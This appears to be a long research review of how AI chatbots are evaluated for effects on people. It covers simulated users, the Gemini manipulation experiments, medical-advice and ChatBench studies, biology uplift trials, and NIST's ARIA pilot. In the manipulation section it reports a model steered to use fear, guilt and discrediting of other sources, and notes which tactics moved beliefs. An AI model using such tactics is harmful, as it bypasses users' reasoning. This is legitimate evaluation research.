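Outside evaluators use simulated users too. In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research organisation, published a test of 77 model variants from several developers in more than 50,000 simulated conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. Transluce made the simulations more realistic using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people seek mental health support from their chatbots. It found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle when the signs are less clear, as in creative writing or roleplay about suicide.

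### What the grader knows about the user

A reply that is safe for most people can be dangerous for some. Advice to skip meals, for example, is riskier for someone with an eating disorder. OpenAI partly accounts for this with separate tests for users under 18, which apply stricter limits. On these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 for emotional reliance. But circumstances other than age also matter, and a grader that reads only the conversation can't account for them unless they are evident from it.

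Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much this matters for advice on health and personal finance. They used Reddit posts to write questions that anyone might ask, about topics such as managing debt and buying a home. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

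Another language model, OpenAI's o3, graded the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without any information about the user and once with a client's profile. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". With the profiles of highly vulnerable clients, the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For clients of medium vulnerability, scores for health advice dropped by about one point and scores for financial advice hardly changed. For clients of low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6, so the scores given without a profile were slightly too low for them.

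Real users often mention their circumstances, which might let the chatbot adapt its advice. So Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and another used those that regular users of language models said they were most likely to disclose. The choice made no significant difference, partly because the two lists overlapped heavily. For highly vulnerable clients, the extra facts raised the score from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the grade that o3 gave without a profile.

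The size of these gaps is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's grades against those of doctors or financial advisers. A model given a list of hardships may mark an answer down further than an expert would. The pattern held for all three chatbots and both subjects, which the researchers take as preliminary evidence that the grader is reliable. But o3 graded every answer, so a bias in o3 could produce the same pattern. The study still shows that the grade can depend heavily on information that most automated tests leave out.

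### How simulated users differ from real ones

A test with simulated users also relies on them behaving like real people. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) checked this against 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, including mental health, job applications and travel planning. In each conversation, a person worked on one task over at least four turns. The researchers summarised the task, told a simulated user to pursue it with a chatbot, and compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions, such as the user's intent, emotion, feedback and grammatical errors.

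Liu and colleagues tested seven user simulators. Six were general language models that they had instructed to play a user. Other researchers had trained the seventh, UserLM, on real users' messages. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six instructed models wrote between 309 and 2,102 and UserLM wrote 90. Simulated users also tended to reveal more about themselves, express joy more often and give much more positive feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to talk to than real people, so tests that rely on them may overestimate how well a chatbot performs.

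A simulated user must react to the chatbot as a person would, as well as match people's average behaviour. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A simulator received each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. Huang compared this message with the real user's in the 1,777 conversations where both the simulator and the user had replied.

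Real users pushed back after 20.5% of the assistant's challenges and 8.2% of its endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a grading model judged false, Luna disputed the endorsement 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

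This would be a serious flaw in a test about delusions, because a simulated user who corrects their own false belief as soon as the chatbot endorses it cannot represent someone whose belief grows stronger with each endorsement. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies did not fix the problem.

Huang's result depends on the simulator and on what counts as pushback. Luna often answered a challenge by claiming that the assistant had misunderstood its request. If all such replies count as pushback, the gap between Luna and real users disappears. Three other models, GPT-6.1 Sol (also from OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, were closer to real users in how their reactions changed with the assistant's stance, but they pushed back too often overall. Sonnet did so after half of all challenges. Huang recommends checking each simulator separately.

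Neither study tested the simulated users in OpenAI's system cards. Those users are adversarial by design, which may offset simulated users' usual tendency to be too agreeable, or may produce conversations that few real people would have. OpenAI calls them realistic but reports no comparison with conversations involving people in distress, so any error in its scores could make them too high or too low.

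### From policy violations to dependence

Even a perfect simulation would measure only the chatbot's behavior. A score of 0.96 for emotional reliance means that a grading model judged that 96% of the chatbot's messages followed OpenAI's policy. It does not estimate how many people became dependent. A person could grow attached to a chatbot that never breaks the policy or be unaffected by one that often does. In experiments on manipulation, how often a model tries to influence people has not reliably predicted how often it succeeds.

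Developers could still make such scores more informative. Ibrahim and colleagues propose starting with experiments that vary a specific model behaviour and measure its effect on people's beliefs, decisions, feelings or dependence. If the experiments establish a link, a cheap automated test for that behaviour can then serve as a proxy for the harm. To study emotional reliance, researchers would have to follow participants long enough to see dependence form, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that current research platforms mainly support single-session studies.

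## Short experiments with human participants

In a single-session experiment, people use a chatbot for a few minutes and researchers measure what they then believe, know or do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such experiments, which tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. This was a first-party evaluation by a team at Google that includes Weidinger, one of the people who proposed the three layers. Google had already published some of the results when it released the model.

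Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the other person can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses that person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They measured how often the model attempts manipulation (propensity) separately from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

### How the manipulation experiments worked

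1. Each participant gave a starting position on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated their support for a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or rated their preference between two food supplements.
2. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group read six cards that favoured one side. The other two chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while Gemini followed a hidden instruction to argue for one side. Under "explicit steering", the instruction also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under "non-explicit steering", it gave Gemini only the goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive.
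3. Participants gave their position again. A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale that the person already favoured. It counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards supported.
4. Participants then chose whether to act. They could make a commitment, by signing a petition or agreeing to consult a financial or health adviser. They could also risk or give up part of a small bonus to donate to a campaign group, invest in their chosen fund or try their chosen supplement.

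The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. The number in brackets is an odds ratio comparing each chat group with the card group. For example, in the finance experiments, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 316 people but not of the other 328, so the odds were 0.96. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 99 people but not of the other 489, so the odds were 0.20. The ratio of these odds, before rounding, is 4.76. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the card group.

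| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Policy | 47% | 55% (1.39†) | 56% (1.46†) |
| Belief strengthened | Finance | 17% | 42% (3.53†) | 49% (4.76†) |
| Belief strengthened | Health | 58% | 50% (0.73†) | 59% (1.04) |
| Belief flipped | Policy | 31% | 46% (1.83†) | 49% (2.10†) |
| Belief flipped | Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05†) | 65% (3.44†) |
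| Belief flipped | Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42†) |
| Commitment | Policy | 34% | 39% (1.25†) | 40% (1.34†) |
| Commitment | Finance | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Commitment | Health | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Money | Policy | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Money | Finance | 52% | 60% (1.38†) | 62% (1.52†) |
| Money | Health | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Gemini changed beliefs more than it changed actions. In the policy experiments, explicit steering raised the share of flipped beliefs from 31% to 49%, but donations rose only from 12% to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. A test that measured only beliefs would therefore have produced more alarming results than one that also measured donations.

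Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking partly reflects differences in how persuasive the comparison cards were. The odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthened beliefs in finance is high mainly because the finance cards were weak. Explicit steering strengthened beliefs in 49% of finance cases, a lower share than in policy or health. The result for flipped beliefs is firmer, since finance had both the highest share and the highest odds ratio. The health cards, which took the form of focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini less helpful and more repetitive on health, which the researchers suggest may be a side effect of its safeguards.

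The measure of efficacy also includes honest persuasion. A participant who moved money to the safe fund after hearing a sound argument counts the same as one the model frightened into doing so. The odds ratios therefore measure how much more effect a one-sided conversation has than one-sided reading, and manipulation may account for only part of that difference.

### Propensity and efficacy

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the instructions told Gemini not to deceive anyone.

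The two chat groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes, although explicit steering should have worked much better if the tactics were what changed people's minds. A developer who measured only propensity would have rated one version more than three times worse than the other, even though both had about the same effect on people.

The evidence from the other subjects is less clear. Explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering at strengthening beliefs in finance, and at both strengthening and flipping them in health. Manipulation may have helped there, but the researchers did not count tactics on those subjects because they had validated the grading model only on policy conversations. They concluded that propensity does not *consistently* predict efficacy, which fits this mixed pattern and does not imply that manipulation never works.

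People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations do not establish cause. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting its position.

The count of tactics is also imprecise. The grading model was about 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human labels on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. Such errors could hide a link between a particular tactic and a change of belief, but they are unlikely to explain a threefold difference between the two groups.

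Akbulut and colleagues still think propensity is worth measuring because they consider an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning harmful even if it fails. When they generated conversations with simulated participants, the rates were higher, at 64.5% and 22.3%. They attribute this to differences between how real and simulated people behave, so simulations may give inaccurate estimates of propensity as well as efficacy.

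### Differences between countries

Results differed between at least two of the three countries in every subject and on every outcome. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or spend money in the health and policy experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate.

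These comparisons combine the card group with the two chat groups, and Akbulut and colleagues do not report separate odds ratios for each country. The comparisons therefore show that people in different countries responded differently to the whole exercise, but not whether Gemini had a larger advantage over the cards in one country than in another. The policies, funds and bonuses also varied by country. A developer should be wary of applying a British result to India, but cannot use these figures to estimate how large a correction to make.

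Results from automated tests also vary with the setting. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that when models are ranked by how much they manipulate, the ranking in one task does not hold in another.

Researchers can use the same measure of belief to test a safeguard. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, and some saw on-screen notices that identified its tactics as it used them. Participants who saw no notices moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 3.3 points for those who saw them.

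### Benchmark questions with a person in the loop

Short experiments can also measure whether people get good results from a capable model. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and compared the scores of the user alone, the model alone, and the user with the model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and a much weaker model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8b. For the main study they recruited 650 people in the US, who received ten cents for each correct answer.

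The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Together" refers to people who could consult the model straight away. The scores for users alone differ between the two halves of the table because different people took part in each.

| Subject | User alone | GPT-4o alone | Together | User alone | Llama alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
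| High school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

In maths and physics, people were considerably more accurate with GPT-4o than without it, but they still scored 7 to 21 points below GPT-4o alone. People using Llama scored about the same as Llama alone, except on moral scenarios, where they did much better. On average, GPT-4o was 25 points ahead of Llama when the models worked alone, but only 9 points ahead when people used them. A buyer comparing their benchmark scores would have overestimated the difference for users.

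Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Users had often asked a related but vaguer question, for instance by leaving out a number that the problem required. Interaction sometimes helped, because users noticed a model's mistakes, especially Llama's.

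Some of the gap comes from how the benchmark is run. Standard tests often make the model reply with a single letter, and those scores differed from the results with users by 21 points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model write a normal answer, the average difference fell to 10 points. They also prevented users from copying and pasting the question, because people with a question of their own usually have no text to copy. This probably made incomplete questions more common than among students working from a worksheet.

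The conversations can also improve simulations. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on some of them, which raised the correlation between its results and those of real users on new questions from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o. For Llama, the trained simulator reached 0.65, but asking the model each question directly already gave 0.61.

### Members of the public seeking medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues found a much larger gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student developing a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others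 had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search and their own knowledge.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
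| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

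The table shows two points at which information was lost. The models mentioned relevant conditions less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, partly because participants left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary information. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

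Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human participants, predicted these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on relevant exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right action 57% of the time. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult.

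People gained from using a model in ChatBench but not in this study. The tasks may explain much of the difference, since a benchmark question states everything relevant and lists the possible answers, while a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention. The models also matter, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and today's models are far more capable. The study's scores are therefore a poor guide to what people can achieve with a current chatbot, but a model's better medical knowledge would not by itself make up for a user omitting the decisive symptom.

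### Measuring help with harmful tasks

The same design can measure the uplift that a model gives someone attempting harm. Researchers also use the word for beneficial gains, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. They define the uplift ratio as

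U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it).

They also propose a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people using the model by that of either people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. For GPT-4o on high school maths, the uplift is 70 ÷ 41, or 1.7, and the synergy is 70 ÷ 85, or 0.8. People did much better with the model than without it, but the model did better still on its own.

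A ratio can mislead when few people succeed unaided. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% both give an uplift of 5, although the second would create a much larger number of capable attackers. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has enabled something new. In a small study, one participant succeeding by luck could make the ratio infinite.

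Small samples can also cause a study to miss a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues found that earlier uplift studies often had too few participants or did not report how many they had. One had only eight people in each group. They argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers should choose the smallest effect that would matter and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A result that is "not significant" does not establish safety unless the study can rule out an effect of that size.

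*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks relevant to biological misuse over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models with some of their safeguards switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without, though people with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated uplift of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of an effect worth detecting. The trial makes a gain that large unlikely for these models and tasks, but it is consistent with either no benefit or a moderate one.

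The results of these experiments can depend on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, much as GPT-4o did in ChatBench. A developer that tested only computer tasks might overestimate what a novice could do in a laboratory.

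The reassuring result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial may already be out of date. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the trial's transcripts showed the models often giving incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave such advice more accurately than those from mid-2025. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back, and better models may have removed some of the other barriers.

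### Limits of a single session

A short experiment can detect an effect that lasts a few minutes after the conversation ends. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The researchers warn that the effect might accumulate with daily use, but it might also fade as people adjust. Only trials that follow people for weeks or longer can determine which happens, or whether the beliefs that Gemini changed stayed changed.

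Research ethics rule out experiments that risk the most serious outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues could ask people to risk a dollar or two on an invented fund, but not their savings. They also did not study companionship, romance or mental health, where a chatbot might have more influence over a vulnerable person. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to protect participants, so nobody had to decide while in pain or afraid. Researchers running uplift studies use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, and Vaccaro and colleagues want them to check that success on the harmless tasks predicts success on the dangerous ones.

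Researchers also decide who talks to the model, about what and for how long, which limits ecological validity, or how far a result holds outside the study. At home, someone who distrusts chatbots may never ask one for medical advice, while someone else may ask the same question every night until the answer is reassuring. An experiment can also remove people's usual defences. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window to stop them from discovering that the campaign groups were invented, so nobody could look up a claim before deciding whether to believe it.

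## The same systems tested at three levels: the NIST pilot

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops methods of measurement, has tested the same set of AI applications in three ways: with scripted prompts, with people trying to break them, and with people using them normally. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes this pilot, called ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots.

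In the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) cited the three-layer framework when they argued that existing tests neglected users and society. But NIST's three "testing levels" do not correspond to the three layers, and none of them measures systemic impact. Model testing and most red teaming evaluate capability, while field testing, in which people use an application for ordinary purposes, evaluates human interaction.

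### Harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

NIST did not want to test the applications with real private data or dangerous information, so it designed three harmless tasks that call for similar behaviour.

| Task | What the application should do | Example of failure | Risk the task stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing anything after a chosen episode | Gives away a later plot twist | Release of dangerous, private or proprietary information |
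| Meal Planner | Fit recipes to a person's diet, allergies and tastes | Suggests food the person is allergic to | Worse performance for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | Invents a landmark | Confident false statements |

Each application had to follow a guardrail, a rule about what to share and what to withhold. An application could violate its guardrail by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. A TV application that refused to discuss any plot would therefore fail, even if it never revealed a spoiler.

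The substitution works best for Pathfinder, because a false statement about a ferry timetable is itself an example of the risk being tested. It is weaker for TV Spoilers because developers train models specifically to refuse requests about weapons, so a model might reliably withhold that information and still reveal the end of a television series. People seeking dangerous information may also try much harder than people seeking spoilers.

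### Scripts, attackers and ordinary users

NIST required every application to go through all three testing levels.

In model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script. According to the full report from NIST (2025), the script had three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. The Meal Planner prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs under conditions such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease or a $50 budget, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better".

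In red teaming, people tried to make the guardrails fail. They might get the TV application to reveal a plot twist or Pathfinder to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards they reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort it took.

Field testers began with a conversation on any subject they liked. They then used an application for their own purpose, such as planning a trip, and stopped when they had the information they needed. They filled out a questionnaire on whether the answers were helpful, accurate and complete, whether the application had broken its guardrail, and whether they trusted it.

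*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from NIST on how to combine the results, reports that 51 red teamers and 19 field testers gave their views. Experts annotated 196 sessions for that analysis, each pairing one tester with one application. The full report covers 508 annotated dialogues. Both analyses involved far fewer ordinary users than the 1,298 people in Bean and colleagues' medical study. Schwartz and colleagues intended the pilot to be much smaller than the full evaluation they expected to follow.

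### Deciding whether a guardrail had failed

Testers cannot always recognise a failure. Someone who has not seen the rest of a series may not know that a plot detail comes from a later episode, and a traveller may believe that an invented landmark is real. NIST therefore had seven annotators read the dialogues. They made 1,582 annotations, 964 of them about risk, including whether the application had violated its guardrail.

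The annotators often found this hard to decide. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes a process in which annotators receive training, apply a common scheme and then go through feedback and calibration, which aims to make their judgments consistent. The pilot report gives the guardrail decisions with and without calibration:

| Decision | Not calibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
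| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |
| Did not reach the question | 223 | None listed |

Among definite answers, the share of violations was 29% without calibration and 18% with it. A developer who had promised to delay release if the rate exceeded 20% would have delayed it at 29% but not at 18%. But the calibrated set contains only 267 decisions, so the difference may come partly from which dialogues it covers, not only from a change in the annotators' standards.

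Before calibration, annotators who reached the guardrail question were unable to answer it 15% of the time, even though the tasks concerned television, food and travel. Deciding whether a chatbot has manipulated someone or encouraged a delusion is probably harder.

### The Contextual Robustness Index

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Contextual robustness is a system's ability to keep working as expected in different settings and for different users. The index runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. In the pilot it covered only "validity and reliability", roughly whether an application does what its users need and does so consistently.

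Greenberg and colleagues arrange the scores in a "measurement tree", in which each score summarises the scores below it. The calculation works as follows:

1. NIST converts every annotation and questionnaire answer to a number from 0 to 10.
2. It summarises the responses to each question across sessions.
3. It combines the questions into one score from annotators and one from testers. The published figures match a mean in every case except the field testers' answers, which match a median.
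4. It averages the annotator and tester scores to give a score for the testing level. Model testing has only an annotator score, because nobody used the application who could fill in a questionnaire.
5. It takes the highest of the three testing-level scores as the overall score.

In Application B, for example, annotators gave the field tests 3.58 and the testers gave them 5.00, for an average of 4.29. The other two testing levels scored lower, at 2.29 and 3.55, so the overall score was also 4.29.

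NIST published example results for three applications:

| Score | A (Pathfinder) | B (TV Spoilers) | C (Meal Planner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming: combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
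| Field testing: combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparing the applications with one another is not meaningful, because each is a different system doing a different task. Application C's score of 6.30 therefore does not show that it is worse than Application A.

Weidinger and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from different layers. The index combines the three testing levels by taking the maximum score. This is cautious, because a good result in one kind of test cannot cancel a bad result in another, but it also gives great weight to the worst result, however little data supports it. Application C scored 6.30 because of model testing alone, and would have scored 4.16 if NIST had averaged the three levels. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores in model testing rest on small samples.

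### Why the testing levels disagreed

Application C looked worst in the scripted test and best in ordinary use, while Applications A and B looked better in the scripted test than with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that C's result may have arisen because users missed problems that annotators noticed, because the application struggled with automated single prompts, or because the script did not reflect real meal planning well.

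The script is a more plausible cause of the gap than users missing the problems. Annotators also read the field-testing dialogues and gave C 3.56 there, well below the 6.30 they gave it in model testing. Several of the script's prompts read like replies in a conversation, beginning with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant". If the application received each prompt separately, it had no earlier message to refer to.

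Some of the disagreement comes from the index itself, because annotators answered more questions about red teaming and field testing than about model testing. One of the added questions asked about low-value information, and all three applications scored 7.41 or 7.42 on it in field testing. The question therefore raised every application's field-testing score without distinguishing between them. A fairer comparison uses only the five labels that annotators applied at every testing level: whether the application worked as claimed, whether it addressed the query, whether it violated its guardrail, whether its information was out of date, and whether the user seemed dissatisfied. Averaging those five gives:

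| Five shared labels | A (Pathfinder) | B (TV Spoilers) | C (Meal Planner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
| Field testing | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

The scripted test still makes A and B look safer, and C look riskier, than the tests with people do. But B's highest score now comes from red teaming instead of field testing.

B's high field-testing score also depends on using the median rather than the mean. Field testers' answers to the five questions in the index produced scores of 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0. The median is 5.00, but the mean is 3.33. With the mean, B's field-testing score would fall to about 3.46, below its red-teaming score, and its overall score would fall from 4.29 to 3.55.

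The three scores of 5.00 were for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which testers rated from 1 to 7. A score of 5.00 is the midpoint, so the typical tester found the application mediocre. The score of 0 was for spoilers, meaning that the typical tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed any. Annotators also gave B a lower score for guardrail violations in field testing (3.26) than in model testing (5.00) or red teaming (5.40), so the guardrail held up better in field testing.

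Greenberg and colleagues also caution that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. They give this as a reason not to rank models, but it also applies to comparing one application's scores across testing levels. The gap between B's 3.55 in red teaming and 4.29 in field testing could be due to chance. C's fall from 6.30 to 2.80 is much larger, but without error margins we can't tell how much of it would recur in a second run.

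The pilot suggests that a scripted test can make an application look better or worse than it does when people use it, so a developer cannot correct for the lack of real users by adding a fixed safety margin. Three example applications cannot show how often this happens or which kind of test comes closer to predicting harm.

### Effects outside the pilot's reach

The index left out field testers' answers about whether they trusted the application and could rely on it, and how likely they were to watch the programme, cook the meal or take the trip. These answers are among the most relevant that NIST collected, because they come closer to measuring an effect on people than a rating of completeness does. The pilot's index covered only validity and reliability, while an example index in NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also covers safety, fairness and accessibility.

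The pilot also could not measure slow changes in users. Schwartz and colleagues required each application to be resettable to the same starting state, and they excluded modelling a user over time from ARIA's scope. This makes sessions easier to compare, but it rules out studying whether someone stops checking a chatbot's answers after a month or grows attached to it. Field testers' stated intentions may also not match what they did later, since NIST asked only how likely they were to act.

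*AI Evaluations*, NIST's overview of the programme, describes a plan to give the pilot's data to other researchers for a challenge to develop metrics of societal impact. But dialogues about recipes and train journeys contain no measurements of employment, public knowledge or trust in institutions, so better metrics alone could not show how the systems affect these.

NIST also states that it did not design ARIA for oversight or certification. It set no passing score, and a low score in the pilot does not mean that an application is approved for release.

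### Later guidance and proposals

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several people who planned ARIA, argues that understanding AI's effects in the real world requires a new evaluation ecosystem. The pilot gives that argument some support, because it shows that one body can run all three kinds of test on the same applications. It offers no evidence that such a programme would detect effects on society.

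In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for a single application. A month earlier it had released a draft of a more general method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Organisations using the method work through four stages to design their own set of tests around their goals. NIST illustrated it with a constructed example and invited comments until October 2026. Both documents offer guidance on planning evaluations, but neither adds to the pilot's evidence about how the testing levels compare.

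In July 2026, NIST launched a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which returns to testing models alone (NIST, 2026). It runs models on data their developers have never seen. It began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests and automate it fully. Unlike the ARIA pilot, it will rank models on a public leaderboard and publish the uncertainty of each score. Both are easier to do when every model answers the same questions and no human participants are involved.

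## Trials of chatbot use lasting several weeks

Emotional reliance on a chatbot takes time to develop, so neither a single-session experiment nor NIST's pilot could observe it. Three research teams have studied people who talked to a chatbot regularly for three or four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they talked about. MIT and OpenAI ran this trial jointly and released it alongside an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship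 with its user.

| | Fang and colleagues | Guingrich and Graziano | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Replika | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Length | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | 21 days, at least 10 minutes a day | Four weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday |
| Randomly assigned | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; open-ended, personal or non-personal topics | Replika or word games | Five levels of relationship-seeking; emotional or political topics; memory of earlier chats or none |
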